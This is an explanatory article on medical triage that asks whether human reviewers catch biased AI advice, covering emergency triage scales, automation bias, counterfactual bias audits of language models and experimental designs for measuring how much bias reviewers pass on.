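# Does human review keep biased AI advice out of medical triage decisions?

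## Triage, AI advice and the human reviewer

Triage means sorting patients by urgency or, when care runs short, deciding who gets it first. Nurses do it at the entrance to an emergency department, call-takers do it on emergency lines, and doctors do it when allocating intensive care beds in a disaster or pandemic. AI systems can advise on each of these decisions, but their advice may disfavour some groups of patients. The usual response is human review, or a "human in the loop", in which the AI advises and a person makes or approves every decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), but requiring oversight does not ensure that it works. In *Intelligent decision support in medical triage* (2023), van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues used a simulated pandemic to test whether people catch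 biased triage advice.

### Where triage happens

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). It has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the nurse works through four questions in order:

- A. Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
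- B. Is this a high-risk situation, or is the patient confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
- C. How many kinds of resource will the patient need before staff can admit, discharge or transfer them? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, while blood tests plus a chest X-ray count as two.
- D. Are the pulse, breathing rate or oxygen level outside the limits for the patient's age? If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

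Much of this is forecasting. Question B is about which patients are likely to get worse, and question C is about what colleagues will order an hour from now.

A call-taker on an emergency line has less information, because they can't feel the patient's pulse or see their skin colour and must rely on what the caller reports. They also have to decide what kind of help to send as well as how fast, so a quick response can still be the wrong one. *Just Following AI Orders* is an early version of an experiment that Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) published as *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. Participants responded to mental health crises by calling for either medical help or the police.

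On a normal day, everyone in the waiting room eventually gets treatment. When beds or ventilators run out, triage may determine who receives curative care and who receives only palliative care. Most systems for mass casualties have a category for people who would recover only with a very large share of the resources. Triage in a crisis then depends on the likely benefit of treatment as well as its urgency, and a mistake may be impossible to correct.

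### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than their condition warrants, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) measured both across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California, where nurses used version 4, the previous version of the index. They compared each assigned level with what happened to the patient afterwards. A level 3 patient who went on to need a ventilator counted as undertriaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two kinds of resource counted as overtriaged. By this measure, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%.

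Undertriage was less common than overtriage, but it includes the more dangerous cases. About a third of critically ill patients were first assigned to level 3, 4 or 5, including people with acute strokes at level 4 and people in septic shock at level 3. Undertriage delays their care, which raises their risk of death or lasting harm. Overtriage does less harm to the individual patient, but it uses beds and tests for people whom a fast-track area could have served, and the resulting crowding affects everyone else in the queue. Reducing one rate may raise the other, so it isn't enough to instruct a triage nurse or a piece of software to make fewer errors.

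Sax and colleagues also found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, after adjusting for vital signs, past illness and other factors. None of these findings involved AI advice. Reviewers therefore aren't neutral to begin with, so a fair test has to compare reviewed decisions with those the same kind of reviewer makes without AI. The true gap may differ from the measured one because the measure of undertriage counts the treatment that staff gave. If staff also undertreat a group, the measure misses some of that group's undertriage.

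### What the AI puts in front of the reviewer

A laboratory analyser gives a doctor a value to interpret. AI systems also supply the interpretation, as Sánchez points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), and in triage this interpretation takes several forms.

AI advice can be a score, a level, a recommendation or a flag. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their charts and then saw a survival probability computed by an AI system. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026), language models read children's triage notes and returned a single ESI level with no explanation. A recommendation names the action to take ("send the police"),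 while a flag reports a risk or a finding without recommending an action.

AI advice can also be a written opinion of the kind a language model produces. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, doctors answered questions about a patient with chest pain and could revise their answers after AI advice. Before seeing the advice, only 12% chose the right course, a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department, and 26% would have scheduled the patient to come back in a week. Hospitals want AI advice because doctors make errors like these without it.

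Designers can also combine these forms of advice. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes a triage design in which software recommends a treatment and shows the survival chances under each alternative, its confidence, and why it did not recommend something else.

The reviewer's task depends on the form of the AI's advice. If the AI recommends a triage level, a nurse can compare it with her own. If it gives a survival probability of 34%, nobody at the bedside can see whether that number is right. If it gives a written opinion, a doctor can examine the reasons, but they can also change the doctor's mind.

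### Random error and biased advice

Suppose a six-year-old arrives with stomach pain, fever and a fast pulse, and the AI advises level 3. When a line is added to the note saying that the family needs an interpreter, the AI advises level 4, which is less urgent, even though the child is just as ill.

One such case proves little, because a model's answers can shift with almost any change of wording. So repeat the comparison with a thousand children. If the extra line makes the advice more urgent about as often as less urgent, and by similar amounts, the shifts look like random error. If it mostly makes the advice less urgent, the advice is biased: it differs systematically between groups of patients whose clinical need is the same. Aljohani and colleagues put this into a subtraction,

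ΔESI = (level with the added detail) − (level without it),

and because 5 is the least urgent level, a positive average means a tendency to undertriage. They hold that race, language, insurance, income and housing should not change the level unless they alter the clinical picture itself. They also count upward and downward shifts separately, which is wise, since an average near zero can conceal advice that is simply less reliable for one group and so misses more of its urgent patients.

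A formal model in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* also separates the two kinds of error. Advice changes a decision-maker's initial belief *z* to *βz* + *ε*, where *β* is the bias of the advice and *ε* is a random term between −*c* and *c*. The advice is neutral when *β* equals 1. Over many cases, the random terms largely cancel if they average zero, while a *β* other than 1 pushes every case the same way. If *β* differs between English-speaking families and families who need an interpreter, averaging won't remove the resulting gap. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* points out that occasional bad advice can make clinicians err, but systematic bias carries the further danger that people perpetuate it.

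### Four things the reviewer must do

There is a reasonable case for human review. A nurse can see how hard a child is breathing, which the note may not record. She can also stop biased advice without knowing that it is biased, if she sees that the child is sicker than level 4.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. For biased triage advice, this comes down to a chain of four conditions. The reviewer must

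1. notice that the advice is wrong,
2. have independent grounds on which to judge it,
3. have the time and the authority to depart from it, and
4. correct it in the right direction, for the right patients.

Biased advice is hard to notice because it rarely looks absurd. Level 4 is usually a defensible answer for a child with stomach pain. The pattern appears only across many children, and the nurse at the door sees one family at a time. Gaube and colleagues accordingly assign the monitoring of fairness between groups to people who look at aggregate data over days or weeks.

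A nurse who reviews AI advice has less independent basis for checking it than her presence suggests. The Emergency Nurses Association cites studies in which nurses assigned the correct ESI level 59% of the time, and puts their accuracy on question B, the high-risk question, at about 43%. It also lists several studies that found undertriage of minority and older patients. If a nurse has the same bias as the AI, her agreement is not evidence that the advice is unbiased. In a crisis, the doctor may have no better estimate of survival than the computed one.

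Nurses may also lack the time or authority to override the AI. The Emergency Nurses Association says it is "dangerous but not uncommon" for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full. A nurse who wants to move the child from level 4 to level 3 on a crowded night has to override the software and may also have to argue with the charge nurse. Gaube and colleagues also point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. An override button that staff are under too much pressure to use is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, a choice that only seems to make a difference.

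The last condition is easy to overlook. A nurse who has heard that the software undertriages may start moving everyone up a level. This helps some children but overtriages many others, and leaves families who need an interpreter as far behind the others as before. Reviewers can also override correct advice, or give one group the benefit of the doubt more often than another.

A reviewer corrects wrong advice only when all four conditions are met, so she can miss much of it even if she usually meets each one. Suppose she meets each condition in 80% of the cases in which she has met the ones before it. She then corrects 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of the wrong advice. If three conditions are always met but she has time to act in only one case in ten, she corrects 10%, and better training in spotting errors will not raise that figure. If any condition is never met, she corrects none.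 These percentages are invented, and real ones would vary with the ward and the hour, but they would multiply in the same way.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary information, or to stop looking for that information. The term comes from aviation research. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used it to describe the errors of pilots who treated automated cues as a "replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

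Relying on automated advice undermines review at the first step, because a reviewer who has stopped looking will not notice much. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks with or without an automated aid that told them when to act. All the students had gauges, and those with the aid knew that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. On six of 100 events, the aid failed to prompt them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, even though their gauges contradicted it.

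The experiment tested students using a primitive aid on a 486 PC, which is very different from triage nursing. It is evidence about how people respond to advice, whatever produces it. Just as important here, students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for students without it.

### Accuracy and disparity

A clinician and AI together are not always more accurate on average than either alone, although people often defend human review by saying that they are. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, physicians without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Even if the combination were more accurate, average accuracy does not measure disparity, the difference between two groups in how often staff make a given decision for patients with the same need.

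Suppose 100 patients from group A and 100 from group B all need level 2, and the advice is right for 90 in group A and 70 in group B. If a careful reviewer corrects five errors in each group, the final decisions are right for 95 and 75. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, but the gap between the groups is still 20 patients. To close it, the reviewer would have to make 20 more correct changes in group B than in group A, which means questioning the advice most where it is most often wrong.

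Now suppose that nurses working alone would have been right for 66 patients in group A and 62 in group B. With AI and review, ratings are more accurate for both groups, but the gap has grown from 4 patients to 20. Because triage patients share a queue, each urgent patient whom staff now recognise in group A goes ahead of the urgent patients in group B whom staff have rated too low. Some of those group B patients may wait longer than they would have with no AI. The argument that nobody has lost anything is therefore weaker in triage than it would be for, say, reading mammograms.

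A similar effect has appeared among real doctors, though in diagnosis rather than triage. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, AI support raised physicians' overall diagnostic accuracy but widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin among generalists. It had no significant effect on the gap among specialists. One possible explanation the study offers is that the AI prompted doctors to consider diagnoses they could not rule out, and generalists knew less about what can be ruled out in dark skin. If so, the problem was with the second condition, that the reviewer has independent grounds for judging the advice.

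## Finding out whether the advice is biased

A hospital can't tell whether its nurses filter out biased advice until it knows that the advice is biased, against whom, and by how much. Finding this out usually takes a deliberate test, which is easier to design if the hospital has some idea where the bias comes from.

### Where the bias comes from

Software that assigns triage levels has to learn from cases with known answers, and the easiest answers to get are the levels that nurses assigned in the past. Aljohani and colleagues built one of the models in their audit this way. They fine-tuned an existing language model, which means they trained it further for one task, mostly on some 117,000 vignettes, each labeled with a nurse's triage level. If those nurses rated one group too low, the model learns to do the same. The usual accuracy check won't reveal this, because it compares the model's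 answers with more levels from the same nurses, so a model that copies their bias scores better than one that doesn't.

A developer can avoid relying on nurses' judgement by training the software on a later outcome, such as the number of tests a patient had. But that outcome may be a poor measure of need, as cost was in one care-management algorithm. Suppose doctors order fewer tests for patients who can't describe their symptoms in English. Software that predicts tests will correctly predict fewer for those patients, and will therefore rate them as less urgent.

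Deleting race from the record doesn't solve either problem, because other details can act as proxies for it. Insurance, housing, earlier emergency visits and the wording of clinicians' notes all differ between groups. University of Chicago researchers searched nearly 40,000 notes for seven words such as "angry" and "noncompliant", according to HealthDay's *AI Reveals Negative Labels in Medical Records for Sickle Cell Patients* (2026). These words appeared in 15% of notes for people with sickle cell disease, most of whom are Black, and in 7% of notes for people with other chronic pain. The figure for Black patients was also 7%, so the words seem to reflect the stigma of the illness and its opioid treatment more than race alone.

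How patients write can also affect the advice. Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* describes an MIT study in which changes to the style of patients' messages led language models to recommend self-care 7–9% more often.

### How unequal human triage is

The AI's training labels come from past human triage, and a hospital should also judge the AI against that triage. In Sax and colleagues' data, nurses were more likely to undertriage Black patients than White patients. Aljohani and colleagues cite other studies that found differences by sex, ethnicity, language and insurance.

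The groups in comparisons like these may differ in ways that the records don't capture. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) describes a way around this problem. Researchers fine-tune a language model to predict the triage levels that nurses assign, then give it each record twice, once with the patient's sex switched. They use a model because nurses can't triage the same patient afresh as a man and as a woman.

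*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of sex bias in AI triage, cites a study that applied a language model in a similar way to over 150,000 admissions at Bordeaux University Hospital. The model gave identical cases a less severe score about 2.1% more often when the patient was female. This result reflects the nurses' own scoring only to the extent that the model imitates them accurately, and the effect is so small that modest inaccuracies could distort it.

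The gaps in pain treatment are larger. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received any painkiller, and 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid. In another study, half of the White medical trainees held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and these trainees gave a Black patient lower pain scores. This matters for triage because severe pain can qualify a patient for level 2.

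Biased advice is therefore not always worse than no advice. If the nurses' gap is wider than the software's, the software might narrow it. To find out, a hospital needs to measure both gaps, but an audit of the software measures only the software's.

### How a counterfactual audit works

The standard test is a counterfactual audit, in which the auditor changes only a patient's group or a social detail and checks whether the advice changes.

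An audit for bias begins with the choice of cases. Aljohani and colleagues used 352 real visits to a children's emergency department, all with fairly complete notes, and they accept that the results may not hold for visits with sparse notes. The number of different cases matters more than the number of answers. Young and Matthews put six cases of their own to each model hundreds of times, but all six would lean the same way by chance 2 times in 64. That evidence is too weak when an auditor compares several groups, so Young and Matthews relied mainly on 50 other cases that clinicians had written for an earlier audit.

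The auditor then has to hold the clinical facts fixed. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22 of its 9,368 vignettes from the comparison because they were sex-linked, and switching the patient's sex would have changed the clinical facts. A fixed fact can also hide bias if the model just copies it into its answer. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating, and two of their four models returned exactly that number every time, so they removed the rating from the main study.

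The auditor then changes the patient's identity, either with an explicit label such as "a 38-year-old Black woman" or with only a name. A name may be the harder test to pass, because developers train models to be careful with explicit labels. But the result can depend on which name the auditor chooses. One model in Young and Matthews's study seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than that of White men. Almost all of the difference came from comparisons with one of the two White male names, Greg Baker, and it nearly vanished with the other, Todd Walsh.

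It also matters what the auditor compares the altered note with. Aljohani and colleagues compared it with the same note without the added line, but almost any added line can move a model. These are some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba:

| Line added to the note | Advice became less urgent | Advice became more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.20% | 4.83% |
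| Needs an interpreter | 8.81% | 17.05% |
| Stable housing | 18.18% | 0.57% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.56% | 15.62% |
| White | 8.81% | 7.10% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.51% | 8.52% |

Adding the interpreter line moved about 9% of children to a less urgent level, and adding the line about speaking English moved 14%. The bias is the difference between the two rows. Here it favours families who need an interpreter, the reverse of the example of the six-year-old with stomach pain. An auditor who added only the interpreter line would miss this and might report undertriage. The two rows for race barely differ.

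An audit usually makes many such comparisons, and some will look like bias by chance. With a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, 20 comparisons on an unbiased model should produce one false alarm on average. Auditors can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between patient identities. Considered individually, 25 passed the usual 5% threshold, and a careless auditor could have published any of them as evidence of bias. After correction across the whole study, none were statistically significant.

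A model that ignored everything after the main note would pass the audit perfectly but be useless. Aljohani and colleagues therefore also ran a check that auditors could easily skip, adding lines that ought to change the triage level. When they added that the child was having a seizure, their fine-tuned model gave a more urgent level in every case. When they added severe pain, it did so in 90% of cases.

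### Separating bias from instability

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same note can produce different advice on different runs. Suppose switching the patient's sex changes the advice in 9% of cases, a figure that auditors call the flip rate. The auditor can't tell how much of that 9% is due to the patient's sex without knowing how often the advice changes when the note stays the same.

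*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a clinical AI agent, a model that works through a case in several steps, reaches different decisions on the identical case. The researchers ran 16 invented cases through the agent ten times each and recorded six yes-or-no decisions. Two runs of the same case disagreed 8.7% of the time, a rate they call the instability floor. The rate was lowest for escalation to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%), a decision for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its rate.

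An obvious rule would be to suspect bias only when the flip rate is well above the floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this rule fails. If a model rates a child as urgent with probability *p*, two runs of the same note disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is the floor. If the probability is *p*₀ for one version of the note and *p*₁ for the other, then

expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

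Bias raises the flip rate above the average floor only by the square of the difference between the two urgent rates, so it barely shows. Suppose the model rates a child as urgent 50% of the time when the family speaks English and 40% of the time when the note mentions an interpreter. The floors, which are how often two runs on the same note disagree, are 50% and 48%, for an average of 49%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 50%. One child in ten has lost an urgent rating, but the flip rate is only one percentage point above the average floor.

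The bias is much easier to see in the direction of the flips. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 flips would go against the family that needs an interpreter and 200 would go in its favour, a split that chance would almost never produce. With enough cases, this comparison works even if each version is run only once. Repeated runs are needed to tell whether the added detail caused a flip in a particular case, and to interpret any flip rate.

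In *EQUITRIAGE*, also by Young and Matthews, switching the patient's sex changed the triage level in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the audit reported no instability floor to compare these rates with. The lower figure could be mostly noise. The higher one exceeds all six average floors they measured, but those came from other models and from yes-or-no decisions, which have fewer ways to change than a five-level scale.

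An auditor can often reduce the randomness in a model's answers by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer gave fully repeatable answers, but a model on an outside company's servers still gave inconsistent ones. Aljohani and colleagues turned random sampling off and ran each case five times. Most of their ten models were perfectly repeatable, but one gave the same answer all five times in under 4% of cases, so they dropped it from the analysis.

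A model that repeats its answers can still be sensitive to wording. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answers on all five runs, yet the line about speaking English changed its answers in 19% of cases. To measure this sensitivity, the auditor needs a comparison line with no social meaning, such as the "sham" detail that Bellibatlu and colleagues built into their design. A hospital should also run these checks at the settings it will use on the ward, since the floor may be quite different at other settings.

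### What audits have found about race, sex and income

In April 2025, Omar, Soffer and colleagues published a well-known audit in *Nature Medicine*. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's social details, and collected over 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, and more often recommended advanced scans for patients with high incomes. The pattern appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

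Much of this runs in the opposite direction to the human undertriage of Black patients, but it can still do harm. Unneeded procedures carry risks, an unneeded psychiatric assessment can be insulting, and a patient whom staff rate too high goes ahead of someone sicker. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that Omar's team re-ran 100 cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. This suggests the overall pattern is stable, but the advice on single cases could still have changed from one run to the next.

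In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. It advises patients with no clinician in between. The team wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and examination findings, which made 60 vignettes. They ran each vignette once in each of 16 versions, for 960 responses. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms. Three doctors had set the correct advice on a four-level scale from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

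The service undertriaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients, a difference that was not statistically significant. The results for sex were similar. The paper's discussion describes this as resistance to social biases, which seems too strong. Its estimate is compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage for Black patients to 14 points more, and a 14-point gap would be serious. For example, one scenario involved a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. When the prompt included test results, the service undertriaged the White patient in one of eight responses and the Black patient in four of eight. Even if race made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than a quarter of the time.

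The same test detected other failures. When a friend or relative commented, for example that it was nothing serious, the advice shifted in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without a comment. The service also undertriaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses, though these came from only two scenarios, and asthma accounted for 28 of them. For most patients, these failures probably matter more than any racial gap the test could have missed.

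Young and Matthews's null result is much firmer. They collected 58,080 responses from 17 models in 24 configurations, with the patient's race and sex either stated or implied by a name. On the 50 clinician-written cases, they could rule out any difference in the pain rating larger than about a quarter of a point on a 0-to-10 scale. An older study found differences in treatment by race and gender when GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered the same cases, so newer models may be less biased, although the prompts were not identical.

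When Young and Matthews corrected only for the comparisons within each configuration, six differences remained, all favouring Black patients. With its reasoning mode on, for instance, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

Their study is limited because they didn't register the analysis in advance, used only one style of prompt, and asked about pain treatment rather than triage levels. The opioid results are less precise than the pain ratings and don't rule out differences of up to about 16 points. But they cite a preregistered audit of hiring, lending and medical triage that also found no clear bias. It changed only the applicant's or patient's name, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

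By contrast, *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, calls demographic bias in these models pervasive. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied emergency triage and found gaps between groups when they looked at race and sex in combination. An audit that varies one attribute at a time could miss these gaps, for example if a model rates Black women lower but Black men higher.

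### Stigmatising details

Most audits can show that the advice changed but not which version was right. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center avoided this problem by checking the advice against what later happened to real patients. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes their study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers took records from two American hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse. Several language models chose which patient to see first. With neutral records, they picked the patient who later got worse at a rate well above chance.

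The team then added one detail to that patient's summary and asked the models again. They tested 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department turned the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and this harmful shift appeared in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a history of psychiatric emergencies turned the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.5%. The harmful shift was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points larger with stigmatising phrasing than with neutral phrasing of the same fact. Mentioning race, language or insurance caused no consistent harmful shift.

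*Artificial Intolerance* (2026) also tested the effect of stigmatising language in clinical notes. According to Young and Matthews's summary, one stigmatising sentence was enough to affect the models, and more of them pushed the models further towards less aggressive treatment.

Given these results, an auditor should vary stigmatising details such as "frequent flyer" or "noncompliant" as well as race, and count how often those details occur in each group's records at the hospital using the software. If such words lower a patient's priority, and clinicians write them more often about some groups than others, the advice can disadvantage those groups even though it doesn't respond to race. An audit that changes only the word "Black" to "White" would not detect that disadvantage.

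A previous visit can be clinically relevant, since a child who returns with the same complaint may have something that staff missed. Jarrett's design can partly separate relevance from stigma, because each choice can be checked against an outcome. But it compares patients two at a time, while a triage nurse has to prioritize everyone in the waiting room.

### Why one model's audit says little about another

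Aljohani and colleagues instructed every model in their audit to ignore race, language, insurance, housing and similar details, but the added lines still changed the advice in 5% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Neither larger models nor those with medical training were reliably more consistent. MedGemma-27B-IT, a medical model from Google, gave less urgent advice in 37% of cases after a line about insurance, income, neighbourhood or housing, and more urgent advice in only 4%. Across all the lines, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave more urgent advice in about 20% of cases and less urgent advice in another 20%, so its average shift was almost zero even though its advice changed in about 40% of cases.

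The model that Aljohani and colleagues had fine-tuned on the urgency levels nurses had assigned gave the steadiest advice. Still, a line about a well-off neighbourhood made its advice less urgent in 5.1% of cases, compared with 1.1% for a deprived one. The line most likely to lower the urgency said that the child had arrived during a night or weekend surge, which is unrelated to the patient's group.

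This model's good result also doesn't rule out bias learned from its training data. The audit tests how the model responds to one extra line at the end of a note. If nurses had rated some children too low because of how their parents described the symptoms, the model could have learned to do the same from the body of the note, which the audit never changed. Comparing the model's advice with patients' outcomes in each group would be a better way to look for this bias.

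Young and Matthews found that the choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. Switching a model's reasoning mode on or off changed its general behaviour more than it changed the differences between groups. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published audit of another model, or of the same model at different settings. It has to test the version it will deploy, using its own kind of notes, and test again after an update.

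### The reviewer's response

Even an excellent audit can't predict what nurses and doctors will do with the advice, because they don't take part in it. Two hospitals could run the same software with the same measured gap and end up with different decisions. Nurses at one might know the local families well and correct most of the errors, while nurses at the other might accept nearly all the advice, or correct it mainly for patients who argue.

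The size of the measured gap also doesn't show whether reviewers would correct it, since a large error may be easy to catch and a small one nearly invisible. In the ChatGPT Health test, 30 of the 32 shifts that followed a comment from a friend or relative stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable. A reviewer who saw any one of those 30 answers would have had little reason to object. Only an experiment that includes reviewers can measure whether they correct such advice, accept it or make the gap worse.

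## How to test whether reviewers pass the bias on

An experiment that includes reviewers needs a set of written cases and three randomly assigned groups of nurses. One group works without AI, another gets AI advice that treats patients alike whatever their background, and the third gets AI advice that the researchers have deliberately biased. Everyone sees the same cases, but each patient's background varies at random, so the six-year-old with stomach pain belongs to an English-speaking family for some nurses and to a family that needs an interpreter for others. The researchers then count how often each group gives an urgent level to patients from each kind of family.

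### What each part of the design is for

The unaided group provides a baseline for measuring how the advice changes the gap between patient groups. Suppose nurses who review biased advice give an urgent level to English-speaking children 8 percentage points more often than to equally ill children whose families need an interpreter. If nurses without AI have the same 8-point gap, the advice hasn't changed it. If they have no gap, the advice created it, and if their gap is 20 points, the advice more than halved it. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, also compare a person alone, a person with AI, and AI alone, and their method relies on randomizing which cases come with a recommendation. A hospital's records from before it bought the software are a poor substitute for an unaided group, because the patients and staffing will have changed too.

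The group with unbiased advice lets us separate the effect of the bias from the effect of having any advice. Suppose the gap is 10 points both for nurses without AI and for nurses with biased advice, but would be 2 points with unbiased advice. Then the bias has deprived the disadvantaged families of an 8-point improvement, which we would miss if we compared only the first two groups. For this comparison to be fair, the two kinds of advice should be equally accurate overall and should recommend urgent care equally often.

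Testing nurses with deliberately biased advice lets researchers know the size and direction of the bias. If a hospital tests only the software it has bought, and that software has a gap of 2 points, the test will probably be too small to detect what nurses do with it. The hospital will also learn little about how they would handle a larger gap after an update. The deliberately biased advice belongs in a simulation, because planting it in live software would mean knowingly giving some patients worse advice.

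Randomizing the patient's identity, like changing only the patient's group in a counterfactual audit, prevents researchers from mistaking differences in illness for differences between groups. Without it, if one group's children were sicker, researchers could mistake a fair response to their illness for favouritism, or miss a real bias against them. Each nurse should see each case only once, because two copies that differ only in the family's language would reveal the test's purpose.

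Reviewers who know that the test is about discrimination will probably be on their guard. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) told participants in a hiring experiment only that the study was about whether AI recommendations resembled people's and saved time. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, the 50 doctors knew that the study was about the influence of AI advice, but not that it was also about the effect of the patient's demographics.

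That trial compared each doctor's answers before and after the advice, which takes fewer people than comparing separate groups. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may respond to advice differently from a nurse who sees the AI's triage level first, and a second look at a case can change an answer even without advice. The patient in the video was either a White man or a Black woman, so the trial also couldn't separate the effect of race from that of sex.

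### The share of bias carried through

A single number can summarise such a test. Let *d*₀ be the disparity in unaided decisions, *d*ᴬ the disparity in the advice and *d*₁ the disparity in the reviewed decisions, all in percentage points and all in the same direction. Then

share of bias carried through = (*d*₁ − *d*₀) / (*d*ᴬ − *d*₀).

Suppose unaided nurses have a gap of 1 point, the advice has a gap of 21, and nurses who review the advice end up with a gap of 11. Without review, the advice would have added 20 points. Reviewers left 10 of them, so the share passed on is 50%. A share of 0% means the reviewers' gap is the same as it would have been without AI, and 100% means it is the same as the advice's. The share exceeds 100% if reviewers widen the advice's gap, and is negative if their gap ends up smaller than the unaided one. In the earlier example of 200 patients who all needed level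 2, the careful reviewer corrected five errors in each group, which left the gap unchanged, so the share was 100%.

The measure is illustrative, not an established standard. It is undefined when *d*ᴬ equals *d*₀, because the advice then adds no disparity for reviewers to pass on, and it is unstable when the two are close. If the advice adds only 1 point, a change of 1 point in the reviewed decisions moves the share by 100 percentage points. A low share can also mean that reviewers ignored all the advice, good as well as bad. If the software is fairer than the nurses, a high share is desirable, because the nurses are then passing on an improvement. A hospital should therefore report the share together with the three disparities and the accuracy of the decisions.

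The test should also specify in advance whether it will compare effects as differences or as ratios. *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies* (2025) gives an example in which a risk factor adds 5 percentage points to the risk in each of two groups, which doubles the risk in one group and raises it by a third in the other. The effect is the same in both groups when measured as a difference, but not when measured as a ratio.

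Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment provides enough data to calculate the share of the AI's bias that reviewers passed on. Each of the 528 participants read resumes from five candidates for a job and had four minutes to choose three. Two candidates were White and two came from one other racial group, and independent raters had judged these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant picked that person. Every remaining selection therefore had either a White or a non-White majority.

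For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose a White majority 49.3% of the time. When a simulated AI recommended only the White candidates, the figure rose to 90.4%. If participants had always followed the advice, it would have risen by 50.7 points, to 100%. It rose by 41.1 points, which is 81% of that possible shift. The share was also 81% when the AI recommended only the non-White candidates. For low-status jobs, the shares were 67% and 74%, respectively.

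The experiment also included milder biases, based on the preferences of real language models. For these, the same calculation gives shares between 83% and 106%. So participants resisted the advice somewhat when it always favoured one group, and perhaps not at all when it only tended to favour that group. This comparison is uncertain because the estimates for the milder biases are imprecise.

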